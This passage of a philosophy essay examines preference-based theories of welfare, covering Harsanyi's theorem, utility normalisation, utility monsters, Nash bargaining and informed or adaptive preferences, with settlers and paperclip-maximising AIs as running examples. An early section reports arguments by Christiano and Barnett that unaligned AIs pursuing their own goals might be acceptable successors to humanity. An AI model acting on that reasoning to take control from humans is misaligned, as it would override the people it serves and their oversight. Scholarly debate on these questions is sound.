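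The two tests may rarely give different results in practice. The cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan argues that a mind can deal with a wholly new situation only by recruiting many of its parts at once and broadcasting the result among them. According to one leading theory, consciousness consists of this broadcasting. If so, any agent clever enough to pose the problem would be conscious. But the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes mathematically ideal problem solvers that need nothing like consciousness, so we can't assume that a capable paperclipper would feel anything.

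### The goals of artificial minds

Arguments about artificial intelligence have made the question less fanciful. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard both to avoid mistreating them and to keep them from threatening us. A further question is whether it would be good for such systems to get what they want when their goals differ from ours.

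The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks people confuse whether we should be happy for an AI to pursue its goals with whether its welfare matters. We could have strong reasons not to mistreat an AI and still have no reason to be happy about its plans for the galaxy. He suggests that people who expect to be happy with whatever our artificial descendants choose are thinking of them as children. He thinks it would be just as accurate to compare them with corporations, and to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising its own version of profit. He also fears that companies will learn to build AIs that are very good at seeming sympathetic, so that anyone who doubts the value of the AIs' goals looks like a monster.

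Still, Christiano thinks some "unaligned" AIs, which don't try to do what we want, would make good enough use of the universe to be good successors. He would rather give a good successor control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. He starts from the Golden Rule, which he feels applies to aliens as well as to people. Suppose we simulated the evolution of a civilisation and it turned out much like ours. If every civilisation in our position handed its world to a simulated one that would do the same for others, they would in effect swap homes, and none of them would run the 10 per cent risk. Christiano admits that this argument is very strange. He guessed that good successors could recover 25 per cent of the value we would lose by building unaligned AI, but said that further thought might move the figure to zero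 or above 90 per cent. He would still much prefer an aligned AI, since it would leave us time to think before we did anything irreversible.

Matthew Barnett is more sympathetic to unaligned AIs. He argues that a utilitarian who counts everyone equally should care whether future beings have good experiences or satisfied preferences, and that it doesn't matter in itself whether they want what humans want. To him, a person's desire for a luxury watch doesn't seem much worthier than an AI's desire for a paperclip. He expects advanced AIs to be conscious, because consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans and so is probably not rare. He also doubts that their goals would be random, because developers will probably train them largely on human writing. He concludes that making AIs share our goals may be roughly neutral by this utilitarian standard, although it is clearly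 good for people alive now.

One critic answered that the most valuable things in the future will come from someone deliberately trying to create valuable lives, not from side effects of AIs pursuing other goals. On this view, we should ask whether humans or AIs are more likely to try. Barnett replied that an AI that makes itself happy for selfish reasons adds as much happiness as one that does it for somebody else.

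In another critic's simple model, there are a million possible sets of values, human values are a mixture of a thousand of them, and yours is one of the thousand. Your values get a weight of one in a thousand if humans keep control, but an expected weight of one in a million if AIs draw their values at random from the million. Barnett objected that this argument would also give us reason to fear our grandchildren, whose values we don't know either. The critic accepted this, but thought our grandchildren would have much more in common with us than AIs would.

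The model explains why a person with certain values should want successors who share them. It doesn't support the preference view, because it measures how well the future satisfies a single set of values, and a paperclipper could use the same model to argue for more paperclippers. The critic who wants someone to aim at valuable lives also relies on a standard for which lives are valuable. On the preference view, the main complaint against replacing humanity with contented paperclippers is that the humans who exist now don't want it. This complaint is serious, but its force depends on how many paperclippers there are and how we compare their wishes with ours.

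### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Many people's first idea for combining preferences is to add them up. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the adding for granted. Harsanyi gave an argument for adding. By the time he published *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), Pareto's followers had made economists suspicious of sums of utility, and the economist Abram Bergson had proposed that each person combine utilities by whatever formula fits their own values. Harsanyi showed that a few modest assumptions greatly narrow the choice of formula.

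Imagine an observer who ranks outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, from a moral point of view. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. Each agent's preferences between gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
2. The observer's moral ranking of gambles meets the same conditions.
3. If every agent is indifferent between two gambles, the observer ranks them as equally good.

It follows that the observer's ranking is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities. For *n* agents with utility functions *U*₁ to *U*ₙ, there are weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ such that the observer always ranks gambles by the expected value of

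*W* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ.

So far some weights could be zero or negative. If we also assume that the observer prefers one gamble to another whenever some agent prefers it and no agent objects, we can take all the weights to be positive.

An example with one settler and one paperclipper shows why other formulas fail. Each agent's utility is the share of the region it gets. Tossing a coin for the whole region gives each an expected utility of 0.5, and so does dividing the region equally. Both agents are indifferent between the two, so by the third assumption the observer must be too. By the second assumption, the value of the toss is the average of the values of its two prizes. The division must therefore be halfway in value between a region full of settlers and a region full of paperclips. If the observer multiplied the agents' utilities instead, each prize would score 1 ×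 0 = 0, so the toss should also score 0, but the division would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Multiplying therefore breaks one of the assumptions, and so does every other formula that doesn't amount to a weighted sum.

The second assumption is the easiest to doubt. If it is equally good to give the region to the settler or to the paperclipper, the assumption implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to either of them outright. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both a chance. An observer who agrees may have good reasons to reject the assumption, even if each agent would be irrational to reject it when choosing for itself.

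Even if we accept all three assumptions, the theorem does not determine the weights. They could be equal, or the paperclipper's could be a million times the settler's. "Equal weights" also has no meaning until we choose a scale for each agent's utilities, because multiplying the paperclipper's utilities by a million has the same effect as multiplying its weight by a million.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's result wasn't really about utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to maximise total well-being, but a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function only represents choices between gambles. Suppose that the right measure of well-being runs from 0 to 9, and that two cautious people each have a utility equal to the square root of their well-being. One policy gives them well-being of 9 and 0, and another gives them 4 each. A utilitarian would choose the first policy, because its total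 well-being is 9 rather than 8. But its total utility is 3, compared with 4 for the second policy, so if we add the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem, we choose the policy with less well-being.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report Sen's verdict that Harsanyi had proved "primarily a representation theorem", a mathematical result about how certain rankings can be written. They add that many economists who disliked utilitarianism accepted the criticism without examining it further, while those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (Weymark 2012), a survey first published in 1991, made the criticism better known. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) conceded that John Broome and Mathias Risse had found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked,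 but he did not think their proposal rescued Harsanyi's interpretation.

*A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* (Greaves 2016) defends Harsanyi against Sen and Weymark's objection. The objection assumes that "well-being" already refers to a precise quantity, so that we can ask whether utility measures it. Greaves argues that the word was never that precise. If nothing determines whether a life's well-being is 4 or the square root of 4, we can use the von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers to define it, and then Harsanyi has gone as far towards defending utilitarianism as anyone could coherently ask.

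The dispute matters less for supporters of the preference view, who can use the numbers even if they don't measure well-being. But Greaves's defence only concerns what the numbers measure within one life, and doesn't establish how many of the settler's units are worth one of the paperclipper's.

### Range and variance

One natural way to choose the scales is to give every agent the same range. We set each agent's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1, then add the scores. Another is to give every agent the same variance, a measure of how spread out its scores are, by dividing the scores by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance). The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord defended variance normalisation in 2020, for comparing moral theories as well as people. It is appealing because it takes every outcome into account, whereas the range depends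 only on the best and worst.

The two rules can disagree about the best future. Suppose eleven settlers care only about having the civilisation, and ten paperclippers want paperclips most but prefer a wilderness to a civilisation.

| | Civilisation | Wilderness | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 11 settlers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of 10 paperclippers | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total with equal ranges | 11 | 5 | 10 |
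| Total with equal variances | 23.3 | 12.2 | 24.5 |

All the scores run from 0 to 1, so with equal ranges the civilisation wins by 11 to 10. To equalise the variances, we divide each agent's scores by their standard deviation. A settler's scores average one third, with a standard deviation of about 0.471. A paperclipper's scores average one half, and their standard deviation is smaller, about 0.408, because the middle score equals the average. Dividing turns a settler's 1 into about 2.12 and a paperclipper's 1 into about 2.45. Eleven settlers now contribute 23.3 to the civilisation and ten paperclippers contribute 24.5 to paperclips, so paperclips win.

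Everyone's preferences were the same in both calculations. The paperclippers won because they have a moderate opinion of the wilderness, an outcome that loses in both. Someone might defend this result by saying that variance gives each agent an equal say across the outcomes as a whole, since it makes the typical gap between two outcomes equally large for everyone. But an equal say could also mean that the distance between the best and worst outcomes is the same for everyone.

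Both rules also depend on which outcomes we list. Suppose we list a store of shiny paperclips and a store of dull ones separately, though nobody cares about the difference. A settler's standard deviation falls to about 0.433 and a paperclipper's rises to about 0.415. The civilisation now wins by 25.4 to 24.1, only because we described the paperclips in more detail.

Equal ranges have a similar problem. If we add a possible fire that would leave the region barren, the settlers think it is as far below the wilderness as the civilisation is above it, and the paperclippers think it is exactly as bad as the civilisation. Rescaling the settlers' preferences to include the fire shrinks each settler's gap between civilisation and paperclips from 1 to 0.5. Paperclips then win by 15.5 to 11, even though nobody is proposing to start a fire. To avoid such results, we would have to agree on a complete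 list of possible outcomes and on how much each one matters to the calculation.

Tomasik's objection to equal ranges would apply even if we had a perfect list. He imagines an agent that will eat either 62 or 63 cookies in its life and prefers 63. Another agent will either have a fulfilling life or suffer days of torture and then die. If we set each agent's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 100, one more cookie counts for as much as saving the other agent from torture. Equalising variances doesn't help, because with only two outcomes each, the gap between best and worst is still the same for both agents. Tomasik would weigh preferences by their intensity instead, at least when asking what matters for its own sake.

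### Measuring intensity

But the two agents' utility functions show only that each agent prefers one outcome to the other, which is not the information Tomasik wants. We know that the torture matters more because we can imagine what it feels like.

Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, thinks we can make such comparisons more precise by using the Victorian economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. If each such increase counts as one unit for everybody, an extra cookie may be worth one or two units, and escape from torture may be worth a great many. But because this method measures happiness, it gives no weight to the preferences of a paperclipper that feels nothing, or to the botanist's wish for an orchid that she will never see. Using it to compare preferences therefore means going most of the way to hedonism.

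Tomasik suggests that we could measure the strength of a preference by looking at the brain. He compares making a decision to an election in which neurons vote for different actions. The strength of a preference depends on the winner's margin and on how many neurons take part. When someone's hand is in scalding water, an enormous number vote to take it out. This method could work for preferences that have little to do with pleasure, but we would first have to decide that a vote in one brain equals a vote in another, and find something in an artificial mind that corresponds to a neuron.

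Tomasik would give a preference more weight the longer the agent holds it, so a wish that lasts a billion years would count vastly more than one that lasts a millisecond. He notices that this might make helping old people more important than helping the young, if the old have held their wishes for longer. Economists usually avoid all these questions by asking how much people would pay, but then a rich person's whim can count for more than a poor person's desperate need.

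A preference can also be infinitely strong. Suppose a man says he wouldn't accept one second of torture in exchange for eternal bliss. If we believe him and give his preference infinite weight, it overrides everything anyone else wants. Strictly, he has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, because the conditions for having one rule out preferences like his. Tomasik would treat the preference as extremely strong but finite. That is a sensible compromise, but it doesn't match what the man said he wants, and it isn't clear how much weight his preference should get.

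### Utility monsters

Robert Nozick illustrated the same worry with his utility monster, a being that gains enormously more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. He wrote that if we add up utilities, we must all go into the monster's maw. Suppose we have 100 parcels of food to share among the monster and ten people. Each person gains 1 unit of utility from their first parcel, a half from the second, a third from the third, and so on, while the monster gains 2 from every parcel. To maximize total utility, we should give the monster all the food and let the ten people starve.

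*A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (Barta, 2021) distinguishes this universal monster from milder kinds. If the monster in the example gained 0.3 from each parcel, each person would get three parcels before it became better to feed the monster, which would then get the remaining 70. Barta thinks inequality alone doesn't bother us, since we don't mind giving a tall person more food, or a dying patient more care than someone with a bruise. The universal monster is more troubling because it leaves everyone else with nothing.

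Derek Parfit replied to Nozick that the example works only if the monster's life is millions of times as much worth living as the life of anyone we know, and that we cannot imagine such a life even dimly. This is a reasonable defence of maximising well-being, but it helps the preference view much less, because a monster could be quite miserable and still want one thing overwhelmingly.

Daniel Hausman objected that the monster is impossible, because the size of a gap between two utilities depends on an arbitrary scale. Barta answers that engineers might one day build agents whose minds we can inspect, and that in practice we often have to act as if utilities were comparable. Inspecting the monster's mind would tell us a great deal about how it works, but we'd still need a rule for converting those facts into units we can compare with ours. Hausman is right that the utility functions alone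 don't show that the monster exists, but they don't rule it out either, since whether we face one depends on how we choose the scales.

Equal ranges would stop a single utility monster from outweighing everyone else, because the difference between its best and worst outcomes would count the same as anyone else's, however much it gained from the food. But equal ranges also prevent us from giving torture more weight than cookies in the cookie case. If we let intensity count to fix this, the monster could again outweigh everyone else.

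Equal ranges don't prevent a group from winning by numbers. In 2021 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom described super-beneficiaries, beings that could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources, and asked how we could share the world with them. An artificial mind might have more intense pleasures or stronger desires than any human. It might also run much faster or cost much less to maintain, and it could copy itself in minutes. Low maintenance costs and fast copying matter here because they don't require any individual to be extraordinary. A million modest agents that each use very little electricity can outweigh a town, even if each agent counts the same as each resident. In the earlier example, the ten paperclippers would need to add only two copies to win under equal ranges, by 12 to 11.

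Counting identical agents only once may not solve this problem, because two human twins who want the same thing surely count as two, and it's hard to say how different two copies must become before they count separately. Shulman and Bostrom thought that the problem arises on most theories of welfare, including objective list theories, because artificial minds might be unusually good at friendship or understanding. A supporter of the flourishing view may have to accept that such minds deserve most of the resources. She can at least say that the future would then contain a great deal of friendship and understanding, whereas on the preference view it would contain whatever the copies wanted.

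### Bargaining instead of adding

Nash's bargaining rule, which divided the region among two paperclippers, a settler and a conservationist, avoids the problem of scales. If we multiply one agent's utilities by a million, the product of the agents' gains is also multiplied by a million for every outcome, so the same outcome still has the largest product. If we add 5 to an agent's utilities, we also add 5 to what it gets when talks fail, so its gains don't change. Tomasik quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who says that players can't alter their bargaining power by changing their utility scale.

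In return, Nash's rule gives up Harsanyi's second assumption. With one settler and one paperclipper, giving the whole region to either agent scores zero, but the rule ranks a coin toss between those two outcomes higher. People who thought the toss was fairer may see this as an advantage.

The division under this rule depends heavily on what each agent would get if talks failed. If the settler and the paperclipper would both be left with nothing, each gets half the region. Suppose instead that the paperclipper is stronger and could take 60 per cent of the region by force, while the fighting would ruin the rest. Without a deal, the settler would still have 0, but the paperclipper would have 0.6. If the settler gets a share *s*, the product of their gains is *s* × (0.4 − *s*), which is highest when *s* is 0.2. Being able to win a fight therefore raises the paperclipper's share from 50 to 80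 per cent, even though no fight takes place and neither agent's preferences have changed.

Under bargaining, a group gets nothing if the other side can simply take everything. Suppose the region is home to deer that can't resist the settler. She can have the whole region without their cooperation, so no deal could make her better off. Ten thousand paperclippers in a sealed box would also get nothing, whereas if we added utilities, being in the box wouldn't change how much their wishes count.

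We could repair the rule by choosing a fairer starting point, such as assuming that each agent gets an equal share of the region if talks fail, whatever would really happen. The deer would then no longer get nothing, and the strong paperclipper would lose its advantage. But we would be choosing that starting point because we think it is fair, not because the agents' preferences require it. We'd also have to decide again who counts as an agent, because each new paperclipper adds another factor to the product that Nash's rule maximizes. If nine paperclippers and one settler would all otherwise get nothing, the rule gives 90 per cent of the region to paperclips.

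### Can the agents settle it themselves?

A supporter of the preference view can't avoid choosing a rule by asking the agents which one they prefer, because the agents will disagree. The eleven settlers would vote for equal ranges and the ten paperclippers for equal variances, since each group knows which rule would let it win. Combining their votes requires another rule, and asking them to choose that one raises the same problem. Deferring to one another doesn't help either. In Carlsmith's example of a city of saints, each saint wants only whatever is best according to everyone's preferences taken together, so there are no other preferences for the overall ranking to combine.

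If every agent prefers one future to another, a supporter of the preference view can call that future better without comparing anyone's wishes, though she must still have decided who the agents are. This rarely settles a question. In Tomasik's example, a billionaire with no empathy walks past a homeless girl shivering in the street. Buying her a coat would leave him very slightly worse off by his own standards, so they don't both prefer it. To say that the girl should have the coat, we have to claim that her wish for warmth outweighs his wish to keep the money. Most people make that claim without hesitation, but it relies on a view about what matters in a life, which the two utility functions don't supply. The preference view lets us avoid judging whether warmth is a better thing to want than money, but we still have to judge how much each wish counts.

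## What if people want harmful, mistaken or trivial things?

Even if we agreed on a scale for comparing wishes, adding them up could give terrible results. Suppose a thousand onlookers would enjoy watching a bully beat a stranger. Each onlooker gains 0.01 and the stranger loses 5. Together the onlookers gain 10, so the beating raises the total. The sum would be the same for a firework display that gave a thousand people 0.01 each and left one neighbour 5 worse off. Anyone who finds the beating worse must be objecting to something not counted in the sum.

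Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, retells two of Sen's cases. In one, a government taxes a rich man to help a poor man. In the other, it lets the poor man torture the rich man, which the poor man enjoys. Sen stipulates that each man ends up with the same utility in both cases. If only utilities matter, the two policies are equally good.

Hare accepted that even a fanatic's desires should prevail if they were strong enough, but he thought such examples were too fantastic to test a moral theory. He said that no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh the suffering this would cause. Harsanyi pointed out that nobody's desire has to be intense, because a large enough majority of Nazis would produce the same result. Chang adds more ordinary cases. For example, if voters' dislike of foreigners counts in favour of an immigration restriction, it could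 tip a close decision. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes economics experiments, such as money-burning games, in which some people chose to make others worse off even at a cost to themselves.

### Leaving out malice

Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy and malice because he thought that our moral concern for other people comes from goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. The sadist still belongs to the moral community; Harsanyi excludes only the hostile part of his personality. In *Laundering preferences*, a chapter that dates from 1986, Goodin (2010) notes that utilities alone don't distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging his sadism. He proposes "input filters", which remove certain kinds of preference before anyone adds up the rest.

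The filter has to remove these preferences completely. If we count the onlookers' enjoyment at a tenth of its strength, a thousand of them gain only 1 in total, which is less than the stranger loses. But the gains of 5,001 onlookers would outweigh his loss. Chang makes the same point about the Nazis, since any discount short of total exclusion would still justify persecution if there were enough persecutors for each victim.

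Harsanyi could say that his filter depends on a view of how people should treat each other, not on a view of what is worth wanting, so he need not claim that sadistic pleasure is a worse kind of pleasure. That seems right, but he has still given up William James's idea that every demand has a claim on us just because somebody makes it. If we may turn the sadist down because of why he wants something, a supporter of the flourishing view can ask why we may not do the same to the paperclipper. Goodwill towards a friend may not oblige us to help with a pointless project either.

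Harsanyi's filter also misses some harmful wishes. Suppose a thousand paperclippers would each gain 0.01 from melting down the tools a settler needs to survive, and she would lose 5. They want the metal and are indifferent to her rather than malicious, so the filter doesn't exclude their wishes, and melting the tools increases the sum. If we object to this too, it may be because we think many tiny gains shouldn't outweigh one person's serious loss. In that case, we should change how we combine preferences instead of excluding malicious ones.

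Ng instead counts only the happiness that malice brings to the person who has it, just as he treated Bob's concern for Sally's pleasure. This excludes a sadist's wish for suffering in a distant place he will never hear about. But the onlookers enjoy the beating, and Ng's method counts their enjoyment like any other happiness, so they still outweigh the victim.

### Wishes about other people's lives

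The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader filter. He distinguished personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what others should get. His example is a law school that excludes black students. A white applicant may support the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. External preferences can also be friendly, like those of a man who is glad when black people do well but gladder when white people do.

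Dworkin thought utilitarianism was attractive because it treats everyone's wishes equally, and that counting external preferences, which are preferences about what other people get, undermines this. Suppose a black applicant and a white applicant both want the last available place with a strength of 1. Ten strangers with nothing at stake each prefer, with a strength of 0.1, that a white person get it. The white applicant then wins by 2 to 1 because of what the strangers think of the black applicant.

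Dworkin called this double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out the strangers' preferences would be undercounting, because it denies equal concern to the people who hold them. Chang ultimately accepts a version of Dworkin's distinction but thinks Hart has a point, because counting the strangers' preferences looks like double counting only if we have already decided that those preferences shouldn't count.

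Dworkin later gave a different argument, about Nazis who want Jews to have less simply because they are Jews. This preference expresses a political theory that competes with utilitarianism. A utilitarian believes that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, so she must think the Nazi theory is false, and Dworkin concluded that she can't consistently treat it as one more taste to satisfy. But as Chang says, she can consistently think a theory is false and still count the wishes of people who believe it. Her position is awkward, though, because she will sometimes sacrifice people's own interests to a view she rejects, just because it is popular. Dworkin's argument would also exclude much more than Nazi preferences. Rawls's theory of justice competes with utilitarianism as well, so his followers' wishes for a fairer society would be excluded too.

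Filtering out external preferences can even lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than an available alternative. In a well-known example of Sen's, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If we count only each man's preference about his own reading, the lewd man reads the book and the prude doesn't. But both men would prefer that the prude read it instead.

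The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that every standard of fairness has this defect, because anyone who looks at more than people's utilities will sometimes have to favour a rule that makes everybody worse off. Chang replies that we can give unanimous preferences priority and apply standards of fairness only when people disagree. The prude then gets the book. This removes the paradox, but it means an external preference counts only when everyone agrees about the outcome.

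### Strangers and distant places

Derek Parfit described meeting a stranger on a train who has a seemingly fatal disease. He feels sorry for her and strongly wants her to recover. They never meet again, and years later she gets well without his knowledge. As with the botanist's orchid, it is hard to believe that her recovery makes Parfit's life go better.

A desire theorist can answer by counting only preferences about one's own life, but it isn't always clear which preferences these are. Parfit imagined an exiled parent who never hears of his children again. If his son can't find work because of the education the parent gave him, the parent has failed at something he was trying to do, and his own life has plausibly gone worse. If a storm kills the son instead, the parent's wish for a happy son is just as badly frustrated, but it is less clear that this is a failure in the parent's own life.

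The preference view doesn't need this restriction, because it doesn't claim that satisfying a preference always benefits the person who has it. If its supporters adopted the restriction anyway, they would have little left to say about the long-term future. The conservationist wants the forest to stand even if he never visits it. The settler hopes her great-grandchildren will have music, and the paperclipper wants paperclips it will never see. None of these preferences concerns the agent's own life or enjoyment, so Parfit's restriction and Dworkin's filter would both remove them. Dworkin was thinking about citizens who compete for places and jobs, but in a dispute over a distant region of space, almost everybody's preferences are external.

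### Correcting mistakes

The preference view deals more easily with wishes that rest on mistakes, like the settler's wish to build on a flood plain. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for a medicine that won't work against it. We can correct him without an opinion about what people should want, because he already wants to get well.

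Other philosophers refined the idea of an informed preference. In 1986, Peter Railton described Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Railton asked what a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want, and the answer is clear fluids. He put the question this way because a fully informed person may have no use for things an ignorant one needs, such as a guidebook. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person pictures the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly, and her desire is rational if it survives. Brandt ruled out rewards, appeals to authority and evaluative language so that nobody could use the procedure to talk her into better values.

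The preference theorist can deny that idealising preferences brings in a view of what is worth wanting, on the grounds that information and consistency are neutral standards, which don't favour music over paperclips. The paperclipper supports her case, since it may know every relevant fact, have perfectly consistent preferences and still want paperclips. But a sadist may also know exactly how much his victim suffers, and this knowledge may be what he enjoys. If the standards are neutral, they can't exclude a preference like his, whose only fault is its content.

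Harsanyi also requires that a preference be genuine. He excludes the apparent preferences of neurotics who wash their hands many times a day, and of people who have convinced themselves that they like whatever is fashionable. His test for drug addicts is reasonable. If an addict decides after careful thought to stop, and shows he means it by seeking medical help, his real preference is to stop, however often he gives in. Harsanyi also accepts the preference of an addict who decides after careful thought that he is better off continuing. He accepts Freud's refusal of strong painkillers during his last illness too, because Freud preferred thinking in torment to being unable to think clearly.

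The test is harder to apply to a hand-washer who has no wish to stop. Harsanyi says such people wash "for no obvious reason" and act under an inner compulsion. A person who practises the violin for six hours a day may feel just as driven, but we are much less likely to say that she doesn't really want to play. If both people are content and we call one behaviour a compulsion and the other a vocation, we may be judging partly by our opinion of hand-washing and violins.

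Tomasik imagines a pig whose overriding desire is to be tortured. The torture is agony and gives the pig no pleasure, but its desire only gets stronger while the torture lasts. The pig hasn't overlooked any facts. Tomasik suggests that such a mind might result from faulty wiring that reverses the signal from the emotional centre on its way to the centre that controls behaviour. If most of the pig's brain is against the torture, we can treat its stated desire as the result of a rigged election and stop the torture.

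Most people would want to rescue the pig, but this method could justify a lot of interference. Tomasik considers someone who won't accept a kick in the knee in exchange for a day at an amusement park, even though his neurons would on balance favour the deal. Tomasik is inclined not to force him. It's also unclear why the pig's emotional centre should be what shows its real preference. We could equally say that its motivational centre expresses what the pig wants and its emotional centre merely makes this unpleasant. We side with the emotional centre because we think agony is bad, which is the reason a hedonist would give.

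### Who is the fully informed person?

Facts can change what people want without correcting any error. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out that if we vividly pictured our companions' digestive systems at work, we might no longer want to eat with them. Brandt could reply that these facts aren't relevant to whether dinner is worth having. But we can't use a person's desires to decide which facts are relevant if we need those facts to decide which of her desires to trust.

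David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could have all the information. To know which of her possible lives is best, a person has to know what each would be like from the inside, and she can't learn that from a written description. Suppose she tries the lives one after another, and one of them is the life of an Amish woman who doesn't know what the rest of society offers. If she has already lived as a film star, she can't experience the Amish life as that woman does. We could erase her memory after each life and give all the memories back at the end. But she would then remember judging each life by the values she held while living it. Those values differed, and she can't work out from information alone which judgement to trust.

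Sobel also worried that such an advanced being might see her ordinary self's life much as we see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that it isn't worth continuing. Railton's formulation doesn't prevent this, since it still relies on what she wants for her ordinary self.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person may have no reason to accept the verdict even if one exists. Taking in so much information would require powers of memory and imagination that the person lacks, and would change their character. A timid conservationist might become someone bold and unsentimental who finds forests dull. He could fairly ask why that person's opinion should decide what is good for him. We might allow only changes that leave him recognisably himself, or that make him a better judge. But if we choose changes because they make him a better judge, we are already assuming something about what good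 judgement is.

The preference theorist can reply that these objections don't affect ordinary cases, since we can know which medicine Ron would want without imagining a being who has lived every life. Tomasik admits that different ways of idealising preferences may give very different results, but he would rather choose a plausible one than give up idealising. This is sensible advice for a doctor but less reassuring for someone deciding what to do with a galaxy. If two procedures are equally plausible and one favours the forest while the other favours the city, the choice of procedure determines the outcome. Proposals to have a machine work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection face the same difficulty.

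### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. He no longer wants them, so on the preference view he seems to lose nothing by going without. Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to ask why satisfying people's wants should be the standard of a just society if injustice can shape those wants. The fable may give us a reason to doubt this way of thinking, in which politics combines people's preferences and takes them as given. Elster (1986) contrasts it with other views of politics.

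Martha Nussbaum found a more serious case in rural Andhra Pradesh, India, where she talked to women who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to compare it with other people's. If we had asked them before the programme what they wanted, they might not have ranked clean water highly.

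The preference theorist can treat both cases as missing information. The fox is wrong about the grapes, and the women wanted better conditions once they knew what was possible. The theorist can say that better conditions were the women's informed preference all along. But the programme may also have taught them that they deserved more, which is a value judgement. From the outside, it's difficult to tell whether the programme informed them or changed their minds about what to expect from life.

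She would exclude too much if she instead ignored every preference that people form by adapting to what they can get. A runner who injures her knee may come to love chess without deciding to, and few people would say we should discount that preference. Elster tried to distinguish unconscious adaptation from a deliberate effort to want what one can have, but neither the runner nor the women in Andhra Pradesh adapted deliberately. If we trust the runner's contentment and not theirs, it is probably because we think people can live well without running but not without clean water.

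Nussbaum openly takes a view of what is worth having. She lists things that everyone should be able to have or do, including bodily health, education and friendship. Her view is mild, because she wants people to have these opportunities but doesn't insist that they use them. The preference theorist's best alternative is to ask people who have experienced both conditions. Hardly anybody who has had clean water chooses to go back to living without it, so the preference theorist doesn't need Nussbaum's list for this case. The method works less well if living in each condition teaches people to prefer it.

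### Counting grass

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined an intelligent man who solves difficult mathematical problems for a living but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls thought we would first look for another explanation, such as a neurosis that made the man avoid human company. If we found none, his theory of a person's good implied that counting grass really was good for this man, and Rawls accepted that.

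The preference theorist can also accept that counting grass is good for the grass-counter. Harsanyi gives the best argument for doing so, in a reply to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who thinks people want friendship because they understand that it is good for them. Harsanyi says that friendship is good for us because we are social animals, and that it would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures who couldn't enjoy each other's company. Likewise, science would have no intrinsic value for creatures without curiosity. If our desires make friendship good for us, the grass-counter's desires can make counting grass good for the grass-counter.

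Harsanyi's examples are convincing, but they only show that a thing can't be good for creatures who have no interest in it, not that *anything* becomes good for a creature who wants it. Someone with a hybrid theory of welfare can agree that friendship is worthless to the solitary creatures and still say that the grass-counter is wasting his life. But she has to explain what makes friendship worth wanting, which Harsanyi complains that Scanlon never does.

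It is easy to be generous to the grass-counter because he needs only a lawn. In *Preference and Urgency* (1975), Scanlon considered a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon denied that the man's claim to other people's help with the monument is as strong as his claim to their help in getting enough to eat. But if we measure claims by the strength of preferences, the monument should come first.

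We could give the man money and let him decide. But if he spends it on the monument and is still hungry, we have to decide whether to feed him as well. The preference theorist might say that aid agencies should stick to food because hunger is easy to check, while anyone can claim to want a monument desperately. This is a good practical reason that doesn't depend on any opinion about monuments, but it wouldn't apply if we could measure the man's devotion accurately. She would then have to put the monument first, or agree with Scanlon that food is more urgent than some things people want more than food.

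This case doesn't clearly support the flourishing view. A great monument might be a finer achievement than anything else the man will do, and a perfectionist might think it matters more than his diet. Scanlon's claim is about what people owe each other, which isn't the same as what would make the world best.

### What preferences leave out

In most of these cases we wanted to know *why* somebody wanted something. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences lack this information. They are writing about attempts to make artificial intelligence act in accordance with human values. Developers often ask people which of two answers from a chatbot is better, then train it to give answers like the ones people chose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this method, like much other work in the field, treats preferences as more basic than they are.

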